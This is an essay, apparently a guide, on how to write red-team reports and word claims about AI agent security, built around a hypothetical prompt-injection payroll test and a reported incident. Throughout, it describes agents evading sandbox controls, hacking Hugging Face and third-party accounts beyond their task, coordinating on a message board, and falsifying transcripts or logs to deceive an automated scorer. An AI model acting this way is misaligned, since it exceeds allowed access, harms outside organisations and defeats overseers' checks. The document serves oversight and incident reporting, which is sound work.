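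Reporting capability, use and harm on separate lines could also make reports faster. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". In August, OpenAI could have reported the capability and the use and marked the harm as unknown, which would have given Services Australia four more weeks to close the flaw and search its own logs.

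## The red-team report: what a reader needs in order to check a finding

Suppose the company reports that an employee can obtain a colleague's bank details through the mail assistant. Managers can't tell from that statement whether the tester saw this happen once or a hundred times, or whether it would still happen today. They need the report from the red team, the people or programs authorized by a system's owner to attack it to find weaknesses.

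### What penetration testers already report

Red-team reports on agents take most of their conventions from penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems with its consent, using the methods of real attackers. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* covers the whole process. The *Reporting* chapter of another public guide, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), sets out what the written report should contain.

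Before the test, the testers and the owner agree on a plan that lists which systems the testers may and may not attack. NIST's example of an off-limits system is a payroll database too important to risk. If another organisation owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing. The plan also lists forbidden activities, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". Clear limits matter even more for agents. In AISI's July runs, nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. A separate document, the rules of engagement, can authorise acts that the owner's policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a machine.

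During the test, the testers log the time, the tester's name, the machines involved, the tool and the command. The log lets the owner distinguish the testers from a real intruder who attacks in the same week.

Under PTES, the report has a summary for managers and a technical part with the scope, the attack path, the level of access gained, the evidence and the suggested repairs. It also covers the targets the testers failed to break into and the countermeasures that worked. The report must list any changes to the objectives during the test, so a tester who failed to reach payroll can't make the mailbox the goal instead without disclosing the switch.

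PTES separates potential weaknesses from those that testers have confirmed by exploiting them. Under PTES, testers should then connect the confirmed ones to "ACTUAL impact" on the client. In practice, this means what the testers could reach and how much it is worth, which is still a capability claim because no one has lost anything yet.

According to NIST, testers can verify a repair only by performing "a mirror copy of the original test". It is cheaper to have the responsible staff sign a statement that they made the repair, but NIST warns that skipping the technical check carries risks.

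### What agents change

A mirror copy is less informative when the system can respond differently each time. If the payroll message still worked 20 per cent of the time after the repair, the chance of twenty failures in a row would be about 1 per cent, so twenty failures would be good evidence that something had changed. If a message works only 5 per cent of the time, all twenty attempts would fail in more than a third of retests even without a repair.

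The model may also change or disappear. A provider can update the model behind a product without renaming the product, so a report needs the exact version and the date of the test. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody can repeat an evaluation of such a model, so the surviving records have to be more complete than for a public model.

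Settings such as the instructions, tools, memory and budget would be minor details in an ordinary penetration test, but they can determine what an agent does. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that some of OpenAI's agents had far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. The tasks also affect what agents do. OpenAI gave the agents ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Wijk and colleagues found that an impossible task drives agents to look widely for ways to cheat. A cheating rate from ExploitGym may therefore be much higher than the rate on solvable tasks.

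Software often judges the results as well. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. Their search for falsified transcript entries also missed several known cases, including some by the agent that founded the main message board. A report should therefore state who or what judged each result, and how many of the judgements a person checked.

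Findings about the sandbox or tool permissions need less of this detail. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes both as well suited to conventional fixed controls, so readers mainly need the setting and a test of whether the system enforces it.

### A template for an agent access finding

The template below adds these details to the older conventions. It is filled in as if the company had run the payroll test on 12 June, using a copy of its systems with invented employees. The last column shows what the company can publish if the full entry would help an attacker or identify a member of staff.

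| Field | Payroll finding | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An employee without payroll permission can obtain a colleague's bank details through the mail assistant | In full |
| Authorisation | The head of security approved the plan on 8 June; live payroll records were off limits | Role and date, without a name |
| System | Versions of the model and harness, the company's instructions, the tool list, the memory setting, and the token's scope | Versions, tools and scope in full; a summary of the instructions |
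| Threat model | The sender has a company address and knows the payroll tool's internal name; the message bypasses the mail filter | In full, but with "a name that any employee could learn" in place of the name |
| Steps | Start a fresh session, put the message in the mailbox, wait ten minutes, save any reply | In full, with a description of the message in place of its text |
| Attempts | One message, sent 20 times | In full |
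| Results | 4 replies with the correct details; 3 payroll queries without disclosure; 13 attempts with neither | In full |
| Evidence | The replies, the harness's records and the payroll copy's log, which agree on all 7 queries | Who holds the records, who else has checked them, and a fingerprint of the files |
| Limits | No test of outsiders, of the live system, or of payroll queries that no message asked for | In full |
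| Severity | High, because bank details enable fraud and the token covers every employee | Rating and reason |
| Repair | On 15 June the company revoked the token and gave the payslip program a new one | In full; before the repair, the date by which the company expects to finish it |
| Retest | On 16 June, 20 more attempts on the copy produced no disclosure, and the live payroll system rejected the old token | In full |
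| Interests | The tester works for the company but does not maintain the assistant; her manager commented on a draft | In full |
| Version | 1.0, 18 June | In full |

The retest includes a check of the live system because the copy might differ from it. For example, someone could have revoked the token on the copy but not on the live system. NIST recommends invented data for tests that might expose personal information, but warns that differences between test and live systems can cause testers to miss weaknesses.

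The repair also has a limited effect. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The mail assistant still has all three after the repair, because the mailbox contains private letters. The retest therefore supports a claim about payroll but not about the mail.

### What must stand in place of a withheld field

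The company has a good reason to withhold the message's text, since the same message might work on other assistants. NIST advises owners to protect their test records because an attacker could use them to plan an attack. But if the company leaves the text out, readers can't tell whether the attack took skill or was just a polite request. The public version should therefore mark and explain the omission, and describe the technique in enough detail for readers to judge who could have used it.

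Somebody outside the company should also see what the public can't. The company could give the message to an outside evaluator, who would rerun the test, and then publish the evaluator's name and results. It could also publish a fingerprint of the files, a short value that a program calculates from their contents. In practice, any change to a file produces a different value, so a court or regulator that later obtains the records can confirm that nobody has altered them since publication. The fingerprint can't reveal entries that were false from the start, like the falsified ones in OpenAI's transcripts.

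It is harder to justify withholding the numbers of attempts and successes, because they help an attacker very little and readers can't judge the finding without them. The same is true of the limits and the interests, the fields a company might most like to leave out.

### Why a high score does not show exploitation

The template separates evidence from severity because the strength of the evidence for a weakness doesn't show whether it is trivial or catastrophic. Testers often combine the two. For example, the sample report in PTES gives a client an overall risk score of seven, based on one high-risk weakness, several medium-risk ones and the success of an attack. A reader who sees only the score can't tell how much of it is based on what the testers did rather than what they feared could happen.

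Similar confusion surrounds the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, owns the system. Its base score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow. Version 4 adds a threat value called exploit maturity. *CVSSv4 is Coming*, from the security vendor Tenable, explains its four options.

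| Exploit maturity | Meaning | Example for a flaw in a mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Somebody has observed exploitation in actual attacks | A criminal has used the flaw to obtain bank details |
| Proof of concept | A demonstration exists, but no reliable exploit built from it has appeared in actual attacks | A researcher has published a working message |
| Unreported | Nobody knows of an exploit or a demonstration | A supplier has found the flaw by reading code |
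| Not defined | Nobody has set the value | The supplier has published only a base score |

When threat information is missing, the scoring system fills in the values that give the highest severity (FIRST, 2023). A flaw that nobody has ever exploited can therefore receive the same score as one that criminals use every day. This default makes sense for deciding what to repair, because missing information shouldn't make a flaw look safer. But a reader who wants to know whether anyone has exploited the flaw has to check the vector string, a compressed list of the values behind the score.

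Publication can also affect the score. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, the score falls if someone confirms that nobody has exploited the flaw and that no demonstration is publicly available. A company's private test doesn't count as a public demonstration, even if it succeeded every time. If the company then publishes the attack message, the score may rise even though the flaw hasn't changed.

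Like a "realized" grade in ATLAS, the CVSS value "attacked" doesn't show that anyone attacked a particular company. A CVSS score also wouldn't show that the payroll message worked in four of twenty attempts.

### How published reports compare with the template

The reports on the Hugging Face intrusion differ greatly in what a reader can check. OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from before the attack to the days after it, with a technical timeline. In the template's terms, it is strong on dates but weak on steps and evidence. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt the agents received, contains no code, and gives a hypothetical example of an agent's message instead of a real one. ExploitGym supplies standard prompts, but companies may customise them, so readers can't tell what wording OpenAI used.

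Some of these omissions may protect other organisations or trade secrets. That can't fully explain the missing messages, because OpenAI's staff had shown real messages at the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's technical account is slightly shorter but contains specific lines of code and evidence from its own systems. Hugging Face couldn't have supplied the prompt, which OpenAI held.

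Wijk and colleagues come closer to the template. They give the search terms that OpenAI used to select most of the transcripts, explain how they counted messages, and list weaknesses in their own classifiers. They also describe the agents' instructions, which allowed only one specified vulnerability for each task and included a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI told them that it couldn't reconstruct exact times for most individual actions within the available time and computing budget, so they estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.

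Developers have no common standard to follow. The Frontier Model Forum, whose brief draws on discussions with security experts among its members, says many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing, and treats this as an open research question. Developers can still publish the number of attempts and the model version without a standard benchmark. AISI gave the number of runs for each model in its July incident report, so outsiders can calculate the uncertainty in its results.

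### The terms of the METR and Redwood review

A tester's interests can affect a report even if every sentence in it is true. NIST warns against making the person who assesses a system responsible for fixing what the assessment finds, and adds that outsiders can offer an independent view that internal testers may not. The METR and Redwood review of the Hugging Face attack was an outside investigation, but OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could see and publish.

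Wijk and colleagues published the terms of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions. It excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

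OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the review. It limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. The public report marks paraphrased reasoning with curly brackets, so readers can see which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

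The report opens with the investigators' statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because they could not honestly have made the statement if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it. But the statement covers only material that they knew about and considered important to their conclusions. It can't cover records that OpenAI never gave them.

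Critics argued online that such a review should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and questions, could redact the text, and could decline to invite the same investigators next time. Some objected that the investigators had analysed the attack using a model implicated in it. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned the agents had begun coordinating earlier. An older transcript, which OpenAI supplied at the investigators' request, does show an agent discovering a message board on 26 June, before the period they mainly studied. One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

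Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with developers. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and they admit that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They add that OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had noted in earlier drafts, and gave them many more transcripts. They regard their use of AI as a serious limitation but argue that nobody could have studied so much material in the time without it.

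The critics are right about OpenAI's control over the review, and the investigators partly concede the point in their reply. That control matters more for some claims than for others. The finding that about 700 agents joined the attack rests on many transcripts and a message board, which the investigators could check against one another, so OpenAI would have found it hard to change that number by editing a draft. The review gives no assurance about the excluded questions, and a company that cited it as proof of sound safeguards would be misusing it. "An outside review, with questions set by agreement and redaction by OpenAI" would describe it better than "independent".

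### Disclosure and corrections

A tester who finds a weakness usually tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. NIST advises testers to report critical weaknesses at once, without waiting for the final report.

The owner is often not the only one who needs to know about a flaw in an agent. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the suppliers of tools and harnesses, outside services and users. In the payroll case, the company can revoke the token by itself. If the same message works on other companies' assistants, revoking that token doesn't protect them, and the model's developer needs to see the message too. But the developer may never make the model fully resistant, so waiting for a complete repair could delay publication forever.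 The company could instead publish the claim, the conditions and the results on a fixed date and withhold the message's text for longer.

A victim may not even know whom to tell. Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed the intrusion. According to Forlini, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later, on 21 July. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, the two companies might have taken longer to compare their evidence.

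Early reports contain more mistakes, so they need dated corrections. Suppose the payroll tester learns on 2 July that one of the four successful sessions had not started clean because the assistant remembered the bank details from an earlier attempt. Version 1.1 of the report should give the old result (4 of 20), the new one (3 of 19 valid attempts), the date and the reason. It should also state that the claim still holds, because three valid successes show that the attack can work. If the company replaced the number without saying so, anyone who had quoted the 20 per cent would not know that it was wrong.

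Wijk and colleagues leave some of their errors visible. A note under one chart corrects a label. A footnote explains that they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. Anthropic made a more consequential correction, to the attack speed in its espionage report. News stories and presentations that copied the original figure don't change when the report does, so a correction should quote the old wording exactly to let people search for it.

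## Wording a claim to fit its evidence

Most people who hear about the payroll test will read only one sentence about it, in a staff email, a board paper or a news story. If that sentence uses the wrong verb, they will believe something the tester did not find.

### Six verbs and the least evidence for each

| Wording | Least evidence that supports it | Commonest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| "is permitted to" | The access rule in force on a stated date, with no prohibition that overrides it | That the agent used the permission |
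| "could reach" | A connection from the agent's own environment to the resource | "Could read", which also requires the resource to accept the request |
| "did in a test" | One recorded success that somebody has checked, with the test conditions | Leaving out "in a test" |
| "accessed" | A record that the resource acted on a request, and a link from the request to the agent | Naming a whole system when the agent used one account or file |
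| "copied" | The same data in a second, named place | "Leaked" or "stole", which add a reader or a motive |
| "caused" | Proof of the agent's act and of the loss, and a reason to think the loss would not otherwise have happened | Treating a loss that came later as a result |

Whether "accessed" is accurate depends on what the claim says was accessed. OpenAI reports that on 11 July one group of its agents uploaded results from Hugging Face's production servers to a public dataset, and that an agent in a separate evaluation read four of the files. That agent accessed data from the production servers but did not directly access the servers.

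A claim that an agent copied data needs to name the destination, because anything an agent reads usually leaves a copy in its transcript. On 12 July, an agent downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. "Copied to a public dataset" is accurate here, but "published" would suggest that anyone could read the archive, and reading it required the key.

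The phrase "could have" is ambiguous. "The assistant could have read payroll" may mean that the assistant was able to read it, which is a claim about capability, or that the company doesn't know whether it did, which is a gap in the evidence about use. A writer can avoid the confusion by using "was able to read" for the first meaning and "may have read, but the log for that period is missing" for the second.

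### The parts of a claim

A well-formed claim has eight parts. The table fills them in for the test of 12 June.

| Part | Payroll example | What a reader may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's mail assistant, with its June settings | Every agent that uses the same model does this |
| Act | Emailed bank details to the tester | It changed or deleted records too |
| Resource | An invented employee's record in a copy of payroll | A real employee's details got out |
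| Conditions | The sender had a company address, and the message bypassed the outside-mail filter | Any stranger could do it |
| Frequency | 4 of 20 attempts | It happens every time |
| Date | 12 June, before the repair | It still happens |
| Source of evidence | The replies, the harness's records and the payroll copy's log | The assistant's own account is the only evidence |
| Confidence | High for the test result, because the records agree; moderate for the live system, which may differ from the copy | Both conclusions are equally secure |

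It is easy to name the wrong subject in a claim because a model, an agent and a deployed product often share a name. After the July intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym evaluations. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of the production version of ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and "could" may describe the best case. Even so, a claim that names only the model would omit the harness and instructions, which can greatly change the result.

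A headline is too short to include all eight parts. "Mail assistant disclosed bank details in 4 of 20 test attempts" includes four of them and does not mislead readers about the rest, as long as the next sentence gives the conditions.

### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

Intelligence analysts also have to word uncertain claims for people who will act on them. *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident an analyst is in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends on the reasoning, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the subject.

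A fair coin shows how likelihood differs from confidence. The likelihood of heads is only 50 per cent, but anyone who has examined the coin can state that figure with high confidence. In the payroll test, 4 successes in 20 attempts and 400 in 2,000 both give a rate of 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 8 to 42 per cent in the first case and from 18 to 22 per cent in the second. Even 2,000 attempts would leave confidence about other wordings low if they all used the same wording.

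The two also call for different decisions. If the company has good logs and thinks the assistant probably didn't read payroll, it can reasonably end the search. If it thinks the same but has checked only one incomplete log, it should look for more records first.

An ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that fraud is likely" may merge the two and conclude that fraud is almost certain. The directive doesn't define what high or low confidence requires, so a report that states a confidence level should also give the reason for it.

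The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) likewise provides one framework for probability and another for analytical confidence, but the two countries attach different numbers to similar words.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
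| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

An American analyst would call a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more like a reason to prepare.

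### How readers understand the words

*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American terms on 924 people online. Some participants saw the official range in brackets after each term. Others could click through to a table or hover over the term to see the range, and a control group got no numbers. On average, 66 per cent of interpretations matched the official meaning when the range was in the text, compared with 32 per cent in the control group. The table and the hover text gave no substantial improvement, so a glossary at the back of a security report will probably do little good.

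People also tend to read probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the writer intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports this result from 25 samples of people, across 24 countries and 17 languages, who read sentences from IPCC climate reports. Employees may therefore worry more than a company intended when it calls misuse "very unlikely", and less when it calls misuse "very likely".

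Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. The experiments covered subjects such as migration and global warming, so people whose own bank details are at stake may react differently.

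Research on breach notices has looked mainly at their text. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) examined 161 notices that companies sent to consumers and found that many obscured or played down the chance that the recipient was affected. The study didn't measure what recipients concluded from particular hedges, so it can't show how many people were misled by a "might".

### Five payroll sentences, before and after

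Each row below assumes a different stage of the investigation, so the facts in one row need not hold in another.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The mail assistant had access to payroll. | In June a reviewer found the payslip program's token in the mail assistant's settings. The token's scope includes reading payroll records. The company has not yet checked whether the assistant used it. |
| Hackers can steal bank details through the assistant. | In 4 of 20 attempts on a copy of the company's systems, the assistant sent an invented employee's bank details to a tester. The tester wrote from a company address and bypassed the outside-mail filter. |
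| The new filter stops payroll attacks. | With the new filter on, none of 60 messages extracted bank details. For messages like these, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 4.9 per cent. The tester did not adapt the messages after failures. |
| There is no evidence that the assistant read payroll. | The company checked every payroll request made with the token since 12 March, when its log begins, and traced each one to the payslip program. It has no log for earlier dates and cannot tell what happened then. |
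| The assistant's leak cost an employee a month's salary. | On 3 March the assistant emailed forty employees' bank details to a supplier. One of the forty later lost a month's salary to fraud. The company does not know whether the fraudster used the email. |

The third row covers a null result about future attacks, and the fourth covers a search for past access. Summarizing both as "we found nothing" hides that difference.

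The original sentence in the last row may turn out to be true. The rewritten version includes both events and leaves out only the causal link, which the company can add if it finds one.

### Four accounts on four services

In July 2026, many news outlets reported the same short statement about OpenAI's agents, so their wording can be compared with the original. OpenAI (2026) published the statement on its incident page in an update dated 28 July. It wrote that during the Hugging Face incident, the models had used publicly exposed credentials for "four accounts on four services". They had used one account as an outbound relay and staging path, and another for data storage. They had accessed the other two "in a read-only manner" and had not used them to help compromise Hugging Face. OpenAI had "not seen evidence" of a wider effect on the providers or on other accounts.

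"Accessed four services" is a poor summary of this. An email provider may have millions of accounts, and someone who logs in to one of them has not entered the provider's own systems or read anyone else's mail. The summary also undercounts the services the agents used. In the same update, OpenAI lists paste websites, screenshot services and other web utilities that the agents used without compromising an account or a platform.

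"Used four accounts on four services, two of them read-only" is much better, but "read-only" could describe either the accounts or the agents' behaviour. The Decoder wrote that two "had read-only access", which turns a statement about what the agents did into one about what they could do. If those accounts also allowed writing, that wording understates the agents' capability. "Used two of them only to read" clearly describes the agents' behaviour.

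Several headlines said the agent had breached services rather than accounts, including The Record's *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services* and Engadget's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*. Engadget's article quoted the narrower wording, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed it. The Record also wrote that the agent used all four accounts to attack Hugging Face, although OpenAI had excluded two of them.

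Lacsina's *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* also changed the date, moving the events later, which could suggest that the agents were still at large after the intrusion ended. Some outlets kept the accounts in their headlines, as in Mint's *Not just Hugging Face, OpenAI says its rogue AI agent also accessed* accounts across four online services. However, Mint's article wrongly describes GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, as an internal research prototype. The prototype was a different model.

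One of the four accounts reportedly belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Reuters' headline, *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), mentions the customer, but Stanciuc's headline from the same day, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (2026), omits it. The executive, Modal's chief technology officer Akshat Bubna, had instead told Axios, for *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), that a customer's code had a vulnerability and that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way". Axios kept "account" in its headline but described Modal's case as the hacking of a second company. That could be true if the customer was a company, but Bubna's statement doesn't establish that it was.

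Hugging Face's wording may have contributed to the confusion. In the timeline Axios quoted, the agents' outside sandbox was "on a third-party provider's infrastructure". Fortune reported that Hugging Face then edited the post to make clear that Modal had not been hacked. In the version Schneier quoted in August, the sandbox was hosted by "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". According to Modal, the customer had built an application to run code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login.

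That last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's original statement. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a source who identified Modal as one of the four services. But an application that requires no login can't be broken into with a leaked password. OpenAI's August report confirms that the application required no authentication, but also records that agents had shared a key for it. It is therefore unclear whether "used publicly exposed credentials" describes this case.

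OpenAI later shortened the claim too, writing in its summary of 26 August that the models "accessed third-party systems", with no number and no mention of accounts. The phrase covers both reading one user's files and taking over a company's servers, and OpenAI's agents had done both in July.

### Words that attribute a motive

"Tried to" can describe an act or a purpose. On 9 July, an agent tried to reach the internet and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. A record of the blocked request is enough to support that sentence. "The agent tried to escape" would also need evidence that getting out was the aim, because an agent may be trying to get an outside file and treat the sandbox only as an obstacle.

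On its July incident page, OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym. The investigation was only about two days old, and Wijk and colleagues later put more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer, so "the evidence reviewed so far" would have been safer. Hugging Face, quoted in The Record, introduced its own explanation with "We believe", which marked it as a judgement.

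*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises the evidence for AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. A transcript in which an agent writes "I need to get out of here" is an anecdote of this kind. The model learned from human writing, which is full of such sentences, and one transcript can't show how the sentence relates to the agent's later actions.

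One reply draws on *The Intentional Stance* (1987), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires when this predicts what it will do. For example, people who play against a chess computer do well to assume that it "wants" to protect its queen, whatever goes on inside it. By this standard, "the agents wanted to escape" is acceptable if it predicts their behaviour better than the alternatives.

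OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The figures fit better with agents that looked for outside help when they were stuck than with agents that simply wanted to get out. If the agents had simply wanted to get out, they should have looked for a way out during easy tasks too. The figures don't prove this explanation, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents given more time were more likely to join the board.

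Researchers can test this further by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same time limit and repeating each task many times. Ape researchers could never rerun the same animal from the same starting point. Summerfield and colleagues are right about the limits of a single striking transcript, but their objection is weaker against repeated experiments like these.

Omitting purpose entirely would also mislead. "The agent altered a log entry" leaves out something important if the agent's reasoning described a plan to fool the scorer. A careful report can include the purpose and its source: "The agent altered a log entry. According to its recorded reasoning, it did so to deceive the automated scorer."

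### Does careful wording play down danger?

"Used publicly exposed credentials at the account level" sounds much milder than "broke into four accounts". An employee told that the assistant "was able to request payroll records" may do nothing, while one told "your bank details have leaked" will call the bank. Critics of careful wording can also cite the breach notices that Zou and colleagues studied, in which cautious phrases often made the risk harder to see.

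Those notices, however, were vague rather than careful. "You might be affected" gives neither a probability nor a reason. The UK government warns its analysts against "might" because it implies a judgement without making clear what it is. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". A company that believes fraud is likely should say so, even if it can't yet prove that any took place.

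Precise wording can also be more alarming than vague wording. The phrase "accessed third-party systems" is milder than the detailed account in OpenAI's report, in which an agent gained full control inside a customer's container at Modal and used it to launch the attack on Hugging Face.

The company can warn people before it has proof of misuse. Suppose each of the forty employees would need half an hour to call the bank, or 20 hours in total, and the calls would prevent any fraud. A month's salary represents about 160 hours of work. Even if only one employee could lose that much, the warning would be worthwhile if the chance of the loss were above 20/160, or 12.5 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on the American scale. The company can urge employees to act without overstating the evidence: "Call your bank today. The assistant sent your details to a supplier, and we do not yet know whether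 anyone has misused them."

The critics have a better case about emphasis. A company can write only accurate sentences and still put the reassuring ones first. The first of the seven points in OpenAI's 28 July update is that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The four accounts appear in the fifth. Checking each verb against its evidence would not reveal this problem, so an editor would also have to decide which confirmed fact matters most to the people affected and put it first.
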